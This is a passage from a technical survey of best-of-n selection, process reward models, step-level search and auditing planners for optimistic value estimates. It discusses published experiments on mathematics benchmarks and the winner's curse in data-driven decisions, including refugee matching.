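| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The one clear difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-$n$ lowered the base model's accuracy. The other differences are mostly within the margins of error, which are about one point for GSM8K and four to six for the other tests. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but left $n$ at 8,192. These tasks have right and wrong answers, so the theory predicts that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ would do nearly as well.

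### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-$n$ more favourably than the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. They argue that for tasks such as dialogue and creative writing, nobody observes a numerical true reward. People only say which of two answers they prefer, and reward models learn from those comparisons.

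The goal becomes a high win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a fresh one from the base model, with ties counting as half. The scorer's error becomes $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$, roughly the share of pairs of base-model answers that it ranks wrongly. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the ranking, so it affects neither this error nor the choice made by best-of-$n$. Finally, they replace the average ratio $C$ with the excess probability

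$$E_k = \sum_y \max\{0,\ \pi^*(y) - k\,\pi_0(y)\},$$

the part of $\pi^*$ that is out of reach if selection can make answers at most $k$ times as likely. In the example with a 10% solve rate, it is zero for any $k$ of at least 10.

Ignoring logarithms, best-of-$n$ loses at most about $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + E_n$ in win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below the smallest value of $k\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + E_k$ over all $k$. Best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

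| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | expected true reward | win rate against the base model |
| Error of the scorer | mean squared error | share of pairs ranked wrongly |
| Distance between base model and target | average probability ratio $C$ | excess probability $E_k$ |
| Best-of-n with the best $n$ | not optimal in general | optimal up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-n with $n$ too large | fails | fails |

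The theorems are consistent, and they agree when answers are simply right or wrong. Otherwise, they differ in whether the size of a mistake matters. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is disastrous, with a true reward of −1,000 where the others are around 1, and a scorer ranks the disastrous answers first but all the others correctly. The scorer gets at most about 2 pairs in 10,000 wrong, so its pairwise error is tiny, but its mean squared error is about 100. Its top choice among 1,000 samples is disastrous about 10% of the time, which lowers the win rate by about 10 percentage points and the expected reward by about 95 points. Win rate is therefore better suited to choosing between two drafts of a poem than between two medical instructions.

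Since best-of-$n$ still fails when $n$ is too large, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws $n$ answers and returns one at random from the top $1/k$ by score. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, it picks from the best 100. No answer becomes much more than $k$ times as likely as in a single draw, and the loss in win rate is at most about $E_k + k\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + 1/n$, which does not grow with $n$. The builder tunes $k$ instead of $n$. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism loses many times more win rate than this variant, even with the best $\beta$. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how often such cases arise in practice.

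The table compares the methods on the earlier example, in which the top 5% is worthless. It assumes that the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that the builder knows the true quality and has tuned each method to it.

| Method | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| One sample | 0.45 |
| Best of 4 | 0.62 |
| Soft best-of-n, very many samples, $\lambda = 4.5$ | 0.59 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, very many samples, cutoff 0.5 | 0.65 |
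| Random choice from the top 30%, very many samples | 0.69 |

Here the random choice does best because, unlike the other methods, it doesn't favour the worthless answers with the highest scores over the good ones just below them. With an exact scorer, the best of many samples approaches a quality of 1, while a random choice from the top 30% stays at 0.85.

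## Searching over the steps of a language model's reasoning

Best-of-$n$ scores an answer only once it is complete, so a program can waste most of its effort on finishing solutions that went wrong in the second line. A step-by-step search scores partial solutions with a process reward model and continues only the promising ones. Such a system applies an aggregation rule at three points:

- in training, when it turns the results of several rollouts from one step into a label for that step;
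- when it turns the scores of a solution's steps into one score for the solution;
- during the search, when it decides which partial solutions to expand.

### Labelling a step from rollouts

A process reward model learns from solutions in which every step has a label. People can supply the labels, but that is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used rollouts instead. A language model finishes the solution $N$ times from a given step, and the program compares each final answer with the known right one. Let $z_j$ be 1 if rollout $j$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The step then gets one of two labels:

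$$\text{hard label} = \max_j z_j, \qquad \text{soft label} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N z_j.$$

The hard label is a maximum, so a single success is enough to call the step good. The soft label is a mean.

A flawed step can still lead to the right answer, for instance if the model notices the mistake later. Suppose this happens in 10% of rollouts. With eight rollouts, the number the Math-Shepherd team used, the flawed step gets a good hard label with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$. The table shows how often steps with different success rates get a good hard label.

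| Success rate of rollouts | 1 rollout | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | Average soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 15% | 73% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

If half of all steps are sound and their rollouts succeed 50% of the time, and the other half are flawed and their rollouts succeed 10% of the time, hard labels are right for 70% of steps with one rollout per step and 80% with four. Accuracy then falls to 71% with eight rollouts and 50% with 64, because with 64 almost every flawed step has at least one rollout that succeeds by luck, so it is labeled sound.

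Math-Shepherd found the same pattern when it checked its labels against 160 steps judged by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and got worse with more, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human judgements. Math-Shepherd still trained on hard labels because they were easier to implement, and found no substantial difference in the resulting scorer.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used the maximum to save computation. Their method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to look for the first error in a wrong solution. It runs eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any succeeds, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. A solution of 16 steps needs about four rounds of rollouts instead of 16. By also reusing old rollouts,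 the method produced 75 times as many labels as labelling every step separately with the same amount of computation. But if the midpoint comes after an error from which the model recovers 10% of the time, the search moves past the error 57% of the time.

Hard labels did much worse in a later comparison with human judgements. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated rollouts with seven Qwen2.5 models, and the resulting labels matched the human judgements for only 61% to 67% of steps. Bigger models did not give better labels. To correct the labels, they had a second language model read each successful rollout and discard the success if the rollout had reached it by revising the step in question. This raised accuracy for all seven models, to at most 71%.

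The errors in the labels carried over to the trained scorer. Xie and colleagues used it to pick the best of eight answers on four mathematics tests. When the scorer was trained on the uncorrected labels, its picks were right 71.5% of the time, less than the 72.7% the answering model achieved with a single answer. Correcting the labels raised this to 74.7%. Also replacing labels that differed greatly from the scorer's predictions, then training it again, raised it to 75.9%. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a scorer, gave 75.8%.

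### Some continuation succeeds, or this model probably will

A step score can stand for several different things. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, define the value of a partial solution $s$ as

$$v(s) = r(s) + \max_a v([s,a]),$$

where $[s,a]$ is the text with step $a$ added, and $r(s)$ is 1 for a complete solution with the right answer and valid steps, and 0 otherwise. This value is 1 if some continuation succeeds, however unlikely the language model is to write it. The probability that a particular model succeeds replaces the maximum with an average over the steps it might write:

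$$V_\pi(s) = r(s) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V_\pi([s,a]).$$

Taking the maximum is valid here, unlike at a chance node, because the program can choose which continuation to keep. It still has to find and recognise that continuation, so it should use $V_\pi$ if it has only one attempt left. If it has a huge budget and an exact checker, $v$ is the better guide.

Rollouts don't quite measure either value, because they check only the final answer. For example, one draft might contain a slip that the model usually notices, so that 60% of its continuations reach the right answer. Another might have no mistakes but be at a difficult point, so that only 10% of its continuations succeed. A teacher marking the steps would prefer the flawless draft, but the draft with the slip gets better labels. Its soft labels average 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the flawless draft, and with eight rollouts its hard label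 is good 99.9% of the time, compared with 57%. Continuing the draft with the slip is the better choice if the program needs only a right answer soon, but that draft may be useless if the program needs a valid proof.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared a scorer trained on 860,000 solutions with labels from rollouts and another trained on 264,000 with labels from people. In one test, the scorers chose among eight answers. In the other, ProcessBench, they had to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there was one, and accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions was combined into a score out of 100. The scorer trained on rollout labels was slightly better at choosing answers (65.9% right against 64.9%) but much worse at finding errors (40.1 against 56.5), a weakness that the first test alone would not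 have revealed.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a scorer that learns to predict separately whether the current step is correct and how likely the solution is to succeed.

### Hard or soft labels

The experiments disagree about which labels train the better scorer.

| Experiment | Test | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Classifying steps as right or wrong | 63.3% | 70.1% |
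| Zhang and colleagues, unfiltered data | Choosing among eight answers | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, unfiltered data | Finding errors (ProcessBench) | 40.2 | 40.2 |

Hard labels did clearly better than soft labels on both of Zhang and colleagues' tests once the researchers had filtered the data. They had a large language model judge every step, and kept a solution only if the model's judgments and the rollouts put the first error at the same step. This probably removed many of the flawed steps that were wrongly hard-labeled as good. Soft labels still had the opposite fault, because a correct step gets a low score whenever the rest of the problem is hard.

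The same fault may explain why Zhang and colleagues' scorer got steadily worse on both tests when they raised the threshold for counting a step as correct on their real data. Many correct steps probably had low success rates, so a stricter rule rejected too many of them. In the earlier example with sound and flawed steps, by contrast, requiring two successes out of eight instead of one would raise label accuracy from 71% to 89%. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting a step as correct after a single success if rollouts are the only source of labels.

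*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues for soft labels on the grounds that they preserve uncertainty, since a label near 0.5 pushes the scorer less than one near 0 or 1. But a label of 0.5 can mean either that the model succeeds half of the time or that there were too few rollouts to tell how often it succeeds. A label of 0.5 from eight rollouts has a standard error of 0.18.

### Combining step scores

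Once trained, the scorer gives each step a number, and the program must combine these into a score for the whole solution. Suppose it has three candidates:

- Solution A has four steps that each score 0.80.
- Solution B has four steps that score 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90.
- Solution C has eight steps that each score 0.70.

The table shows how six rules rank them. The last column gives each rule's accuracy in choosing among eight answers, averaged over 23 sets of mathematics problems. Cinquin and colleagues measured these accuracies with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered data.

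| Rule | A | B | C | Choice | Accuracy over 23 problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | B | 72.7% |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | A | 72.2% |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | A | 72.1% |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.06 | A | 72.0% |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | B | 68.8% |
| Sum | 3.20 | 3.05 | 5.60 | C | 67.6% |

The top four rules do not differ significantly, but the maximum and the sum are clearly worse. The maximum is high whenever one step looks good, however doubtful the others are, and nearly any solution has an easy step. The sum favors longer solutions because every extra step adds to it.

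Zhang and colleagues argue that the right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the product or the minimum makes sense, because one bad step ruins the solution. If each score is the probability of eventual success, the last score already reflects the earlier steps. For example, if a model's chance of success on a hard problem rises from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.8 and finally 1.0, the last score is correctly 1.0, but the minimum is 0.1 and the product is 0.024. In their tests, the last score worked best for scorers trained on rollouts, while the minimum and the product worked better for scorers trained on judgements by people or a language model.

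The minimum can also hide what a scorer has learned. For four of the public scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these scorers were often rating the answer instead of the reasoning they were meant to rate.

A program can also combine scores across solutions. Weighted voting adds up the scores $R_i$ of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns

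$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} R_i.$$

Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, so a single overrated solution is less likely to win. Math-Shepherd tested this with 256 solutions per problem from a model with 67 billion parameters. On the harder MATH problems, weighted voting got 48.1% right, compared with 47.0% for the top-scoring solution and 45.4% for a plain majority vote. On the easier GSM8K problems, the top-scoring solution did best, with 93.3% against 92.5% for weighted voting, so adding votes can reduce accuracy when the scorer is already good.

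### Deciding which branches to expand

Cinquin and colleagues also used the scorer to guide several kinds of search:

- Greedy search samples 6 or 20 possible next steps, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats.
- Beam search keeps four partial solutions at a time and samples six continuations of each.
- Greedy best-first search stores every partial solution and always expands the one with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree, until it completes a solution.
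- Monte Carlo tree search finishes each solution with a rollout, scores only the complete solution and averages the scores on the way back up.

The paper's own method sets how many next steps to sample. If the best score so far is $m$, another sample should improve it by $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, f - m)]$ on average, where $f$ is the new step's score. The program keeps sampling while this exceeds a fixed threshold $c$. It estimates the distribution of $f$ from previous scores.

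The table compares the searches with a method that chooses among eight complete answers. A method's mean rank is its average position across the 23 problem sets, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, last score | 72.7% | 3.13 |
| Beam search, cumulative scores | 71.9% | 4.00 |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 3.83 |
| Greedy search, 6 samples per step | 71.6% | 5.74 |
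| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 4.43 |
| Adaptive sampling, rising cost | 71.4% | 4.74 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 3.26 |
| Greedy search, 20 samples per step | 71.2% | 5.09 |
| Adaptive sampling, constant cost | 70.5% | 5.96 |
| Greedy best-first, adjusted for depth | 48.1% | 10.00 |
| Greedy best-first | 46.0% | 10.09 |

None of the search methods beat best-of-8, although they generated considerably more text. The greedy and adaptive methods were significantly worse than best-of-8, while beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not. The depth adjustment was meant to favour longer partial solutions, but the printed formula favours shorter ones because it multiplies the score by the number of steps still available.

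At least one of the eight answers was right on 79.8% of problems, so the scorer passed over a right answer on about 7% of problems. Greedy search did no better with 20 candidate steps than with six, as the optimizer's curse would lead us to expect if the extra candidates mainly added overrated steps.

Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between step scores and whether the final answer was right. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier, and it was lower on types of problem that the scorer had not trained on. They conclude that the scorer is less reliable far from the end. But part of the decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of the chance of success predicts the outcome less well when much of the solution is still to come. A search that discards partial solutions early therefore relies on the least informative scores. Monte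 Carlo tree search avoids them by scoring only complete solutions, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the searches.

The study covers one language model and one scorer, so a better scorer could change the result.

### When search falls behind repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that beam search can do better than drawing independent solutions (repeated sampling) when the budget is small, and worse when it is large. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and their scorers were a value function that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer and a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

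The measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed solution is right. Coverage equals accuracy only if an exact checker picks the final solution. The two methods completed the same number of solutions, but beam search considered eight candidates per surviving solution at each step, so it used more computation.

On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method completed one solution. Search had fallen behind by the time each had completed 16 solutions, and it trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value function at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty, showing the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling in percentage points. In the last two rows, the training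 data contained no problems of the level tested.

| Difficulty | Value function, 1 solution | Value function, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
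| Level 4, untrained | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, untrained | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did worst on hard problems, where it was expected to help most. Repeated sampling completes each solution independently, while beam search continues only the partial solutions that score highest. If beam search discards every partial solution that could still succeed, later steps cannot recover them.

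Yu and colleagues examined the failures of search with the value function. In 77% to 89% of them, the model had produced usable partial solutions at every step, but at some step the scorer kept none of them. They counted a partial solution as usable if any of 4 rollouts from it succeeded on GSM8K, or any of 16 on MATH. Because one success is enough, a flawed partial solution from which 10% of rollouts succeed counts as usable 81% of the time on MATH. The scorer therefore discarded partial solutions from which the model could still reach a correct answer, but some of them may have been flawed.

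Yu and colleagues let the scorer choose from up to 256 candidate first steps. As the number of candidates grew, the share of problems with a usable candidate kept rising, but the share for which the scorer kept a usable one barely improved and sometimes fell.

They tried two ways of relying less on the scorer. One was to choose the survivors at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{v_i/T}$, where $v_i$ is the candidate's score and $T$ is a temperature. On MATH, this kept a usable candidate more often than ranking by score did, by 2.8 percentage points with $T = 0.1$ and 6.1 points with $T = 10$. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 gives the highest-scoring candidate at most 1.11 times the weight of the lowest, so the choice is nearly uniform. It may have done better because it kept a more varied set of candidates.

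The other way was to finish each candidate once and score the complete solution. This worked best when the program ignored the partial solution's score, gaining 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 on untrained level 4 problems. That fits Cinquin and colleagues' finding that scores are most reliable at the end. Both gains are for single selection steps, and Yu and colleagues did not report how much they improve a whole search.

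### Averaging two scorers

A search can also keep its scorer but make the scores less noisy. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that correct solutions to the same problem often got very different scores, especially on hard problems. As a result, the search kept switching between branches and left many unfinished. The paper's system, FETCH, averages the scores of two separately trained scorers. If the scorers' errors are independent and equally large, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error by 29%. Averaging does not remove errors that both scorers share, and it is not pessimistic, unlike the minimum of ten value functions used in robot control.

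FETCH also merges steps that mean the same thing, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", so that the search does not explore both. For some tests, it trains the scorer on a mixture of final results and the scorer's own estimates for later steps, which vary less than the final results.

The table gives accuracy and the number of tokens generated per problem, in thousands. The language models were Llama 3 8B for GSM8K and a version of Mistral 7B for MATH.

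| Method | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens | MATH: accuracy | MATH: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 81.9% | 0.83 | 35.2% | 2.44 |
| Weighted voting | 81.7% | 0.83 | 37.2% | 2.44 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2.47 | 38.2% | 6.51 |
| Best-first search with FETCH | 85.2% | 0.87 | 38.4% | 3.04 |
| Beam search | 82.8% | 1.55 | 37.8% | 6.50 |
| Beam search with FETCH | 84.2% | 1.19 | 39.6% | 7.04 |
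| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10.7 | 37.4% | 59.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with FETCH | 85.3% | 2.60 | 40.0% | 22.9 |

Here several searches beat best-of-$n$. Without FETCH, they used about two to 24 times as many tokens and gained 0.5 to 1.9 points on GSM8K and 2.2 to 3.0 points on MATH. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point on GSM8K and two on MATH, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. With FETCH, best-first search gained 3.3 points on GSM8K with almost the same number of tokens. But Wang and colleagues did not give best-of-10 the averaged scorer, so some of this gain may come from better scoring rather than search.

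In best-first search on GSM8K, merging steps with the same meaning raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.6%. Averaging two scorers raised it further to 84.8%, and adding the new training method brought it to 85.2%. The program gave each group of merged steps the highest score of any member. This rule is optimistic because score differences between steps with the same meaning are mostly noise, but it worked better than using the mean or the minimum.

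Best-first search did far better here than in Cinquin and colleagues' tests, where it solved only 46% of problems while best-of-8 solved 72.7%. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues' scorers learned from rollouts or final answers, so their scores approximate the chance of success, while Cinquin and colleagues' scorer learned mainly whether steps are correct. The first lines of a solution are usually correct, so a search that always expands the highest-scoring step may keep returning to them instead of finishing a solution.

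### Stronger models and fairer comparisons

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Newer reasoning models often go back and correct their own mistakes. This should make hard labels less informative, because almost any flawed step will have a successful continuation. External search also has less to add, since the model already explores alternatives within a single answer.

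The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues reports that Monte Carlo tree search often improves results by 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by always taking the most probable token. These gains come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. For open-ended writing the gains are usually marginal, and on easy problems a large budget leads strong models to "overthink" with little benefit. Greedy decoding is also a weak baseline because it produces only one answer. In the experiments above, best-of-$n$ or a vote also achieved much of the gain over a single answer.

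To make comparisons fairer, Wei and colleagues propose that researchers report the approximate computing cost of each problem,

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters of the language model or the scorer, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the cost of other checks, such as running code. Counting only generated tokens, as Wang and colleagues do, leaves out the scorers. If a scorer is as large as the language model and reads every token once, it doubles the total cost, and two such scorers triple it.

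### Language models that simulate the world for an agent

In all these searches, the environment consists only of the program's own text. An agent that books travel or answers customers also has to predict what others will do. Wei and colleagues describe RAP, a 2023 method in which a language model simulates the environment by predicting the next state and the reward for each action. The language model is then a learned model in the same sense as MuZero's network, and the search tree again includes random outcomes.

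Taking the maximum over rollouts is no longer valid in this setting, because the agent cannot choose how others respond. Suppose an agent buying supplies has an offer that saves 5 dollars, and can either accept it or ask for a better price. The supplier agrees 30% of the time, which saves 10 dollars, and otherwise withdraws the offer, so asking saves 3 dollars on average. If the agent simulates eight replies, there is a 94% chance that the supplier agrees in at least one. A hard label would then score asking at 10 dollars, and the agent would ask even though accepting saves more on average.

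Wei and colleagues list a backup rule for agents called "max-of-avg". If the average covers the possible replies to each action and the maximum covers only the agent's own actions, the rule separates chance nodes from decision nodes as Stochastic MuZero does. Asking then scores about 3 dollars, so the agent accepts the offer. The survey also notes that RAP and similar methods treat each action as having one next state. That works for a chain of reasoning, but a single predicted reply from a supplier leaves out the other possible replies.

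Averaging does not remove model error. If the language model simulates the supplier agreeing 70% of the time, the average for asking settles at 7 dollars and the agent makes the wrong choice. Using the same model to judge the outcome, as RAP does, may not help either, since a model that often simulates agreement is likely to rate that agreement as plausible.

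## Testing a planner for optimistic scores

An agent that overrates the chance of a supplier agreeing will keep asking for better prices until someone compares its forecasts with real replies. An auditor can split that comparison into parts. For the action that the planner chose, let

- $X$ be the score that won it the choice,
- $F$ its average over fresh rollouts in the same model,
- $G$ its score from an independently trained model,
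- $R$ the reward that followed in reality.

Then

$$X - R = (X - F) + (F - G) + (G - R).$$

Averaged over many decisions, the first difference measures how much selecting on luck or sampling noise inflates the score. The second points to model error that the other model does not share, and the third includes the errors both models share.

### Predicted value and reward obtained

The auditor should first measure the total gap, $X - R$, for chosen actions only, because of the optimizer's curse. The reward must cover the same period as the score and use the same discount. A single outcome is weak evidence because it includes luck. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average over 400 independent episodes has a standard error of 1 point. Steps within an episode share their luck, so the sample size should be the number of episodes, not steps.

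*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner used a learned model to predict where a sequence of movements would lead, and adjusted the movements in up to 90 small steps to bring the predicted end point closer to a goal. The researchers carried out the plans from 720 saved states after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps. The real distance from the goal, in the model's own units, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so most of the search improved only the score, and the gap between the predicted and real distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

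Testing how well the model predicts the next state is no substitute for testing the planner. In *VPFlow* (2026), training a model to predict its next internal state cut the prediction error by one to eight orders of magnitude but did not improve planning on any of four datasets. On one dataset, success fell from 79.2% to zero. The internal states had collapsed. They were easy to predict because they no longer differed in the ways a planner needs.

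### Fresh rollouts of the chosen action

Next, the auditor freezes the choice and draws new rollouts of that action from the same model. Their mean, $F$, is an unbiased estimate of the action's value under the model because the new rollouts played no part in the choice. If $X$ was a mean, a drop from $X$ to $F$ is the optimizer's curse. If $X$ was a maximum or a high quantile, the drop also includes the effect of scoring chance outcomes as if the planner could choose them. The mean of the old rollouts separates the two effects. The drop from $X$ to that mean comes from the scoring rule, and the drop from that mean to $F$ comes from selection on noise.

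Later decisions in the fresh rollouts can follow the choices stored in the old tree or come from a new search at each step, provided that no decision uses the outcome later used to score it. If a reward model always gives the same text the same score, $F$ equals $X$ and this test detects no optimism.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to agents that write machine-learning programs for competitions. They reserved 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to pick the final program, and hid both sets of labels from the agents. The system reached an average percentile rank of 71.8 among competitors after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents reported their own validation scores instead, the ranks were 56.8 and 56.3. Using the search data to pick the final program worked almost as well as using the second set. Most of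 the gain therefore came from scoring every program in the same way, which kept programs from being chosen because of lucky data splits or faulty evaluation code.

### A high and a low estimate

Fresh rollouts check only one action, but Broadie and Glasserman (1997), in *Pricing American-style securities using simulation*, found a way to bracket the value of a whole decision tree. They were pricing American options, contracts that let the holder buy a share at a fixed price on any of several dates. On each date the holder exercises the option or waits, and the share price then changes at random.

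The method simulates a tree with $b$ random branches after every date. The high estimate at a node is

$$\Theta = \max\left\{h,\ \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^b \Theta_j\right\},$$

where $h$ is the payoff from exercising now and $\Theta_j$ is the discounted high estimate on branch $j$. The same branches decide whether to wait and say what waiting is worth, so the estimate is too high on average.

Like the double estimator, the low estimate uses separate samples to choose an action and to value it. All but one of the branches determine whether to exercise or wait, and the held-out branch gives the value of waiting. The low estimate is the average of the results with each branch held out in turn. A wrong decision can only lower the expected value, so this estimate is too low on average.

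*Enhanced Monte Carlo Estimates for American Option Prices* (Broadie, Glasserman and Jain, 1997) gives an example with three branches. At one node the share price is 105.67 and the holder can buy the share for 100, so exercising pays 5.67. The three branches pay 12.35, 0 and 8.20 after discounting. Their mean, 6.85, is more than 5.67, so it becomes the high estimate. The table shows the low estimate.

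| Reserved branch | Mean of the other two | Decision | Value recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.35 | 4.10 | exercise | 5.67 |
| 0 | 10.27 | wait | 0 |
| 8.20 | 6.17 | wait | 8.20 |

The last column averages 4.62. An exact formula gives 7.20 as the value of waiting at this node, so even the "high" estimate is too low here. The low and high estimates bracket the true value only on average, so the method simulates many trees and reports an interval from the lower confidence limit of the low estimates to the upper confidence limit of the high ones.

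Both estimates converge to the true value as $b$ grows, but the computation grows as $b^{d-1}$ for $d$ exercise dates. With ten branches, a tree has 1,000 end points for four dates and a billion for ten. The method also assumes a fixed number of independent branches, whereas Monte Carlo tree search gives more rollouts to actions that look good. For a planner that meets the assumption, a wide bracket means it needs more samples. A narrow bracket doesn't show that the model is accurate, because both estimates use the same simulator.

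### Rescoring with a second model

To look for model error, the auditor trains another model on separate data, preferably with a different design, and scores the same action with it. A drop from $F$ to $G$ suggests that the planner picked the action partly because its own model overrated it. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) shows this effect in a simulated running task, using 1,000 state-action pairs whose true values were estimated from three real rollouts each. The value function that guided training overestimated these values. Value functions trained from scratch on separate data did not have the same upward bias, although their squared error also tended to grow as the policy moved away from the original data.

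Tests should run each model on the inputs that the planner gives it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a learned cost that estimates how many video frames separate two states. With one world model, the cost's average error was 12.5 frames on real states and 12.9 on imagined ones. With another, the error rose from 10.4 on real states to 18.0 on imagined ones, so a test on real states alone would have favoured the second world model.

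The score can still be wrong when $G$ agrees with $F$. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct cases in which independently trained models share an error in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. In one, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily up to 90% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the full dose. A straight line through the origin fits the data fairly well, but it is highest at the full dose, so that dose is chosen, with a predicted benefit of 95% of the best possible. A line fitted to any second sample, however large, is nearly the same.

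Another case needs no such mismatch between the model and the world. Suppose a person with characteristic $x$ has an expected outcome of $bx$ in either of two towns, with $b$ positive, but nearly everyone in the data lived in town B. The data then barely show whether $x$ matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. It predicts $bx$ in B, which is right, and $bx/2$ in A, which is wrong. Everyone with a negative $x$ therefore seems better off in A. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, moving them there promises an average gain of

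$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.2\,b,$$

but the true gain is zero. A second model trained on new data splits the effect in the same way and confirms the promise.

### Refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues then showed how large such false gains can be in a realistic problem. In 2018, a team led by Kirk Bansak had proposed assigning refugees in the United States to the places where a fitted model predicted they were most likely to find work. Published estimates of the gain in employment from such matching ranged from 22% to 75%, all from fitted models.

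The simulation used invented refugees with the same mix of characteristics as the real ones. The chance that refugee $i$ finds work in location $t$ was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}f_X(x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}f_L(t),$$

where $f_X$ depends only on the person and $f_L$ only on the place. With every location filled to capacity, both parts add up to the same total whoever goes where, so no assignment can beat another. The researchers trained models on 33,000 refugees placed at random in 43 locations. They then used the models to assign groups of 1,000 new refugees, and evaluated 250 such assignments.

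Boosted decision trees, the type of model the 2018 team had used, predicted a false gain of around 60%. Two other types of model predicted smaller gains, which were also false. Rescoring with models trained on resampled data reduced the inflation for boosted trees but not for a penalised logistic regression. It removed most of the inflation for random forests, but sizeable errors remained in other versions of the simulation.

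Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 measured the improvement with a model, and 35 measured it with the same model they had used to choose the decision.

Real outcomes offer a way out if past assignments were random. Inverse probability weighting looks only at people who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and gives each a weight of one over the probability of that assignment. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. With 43 equally common locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match. An augmented version uses everyone:

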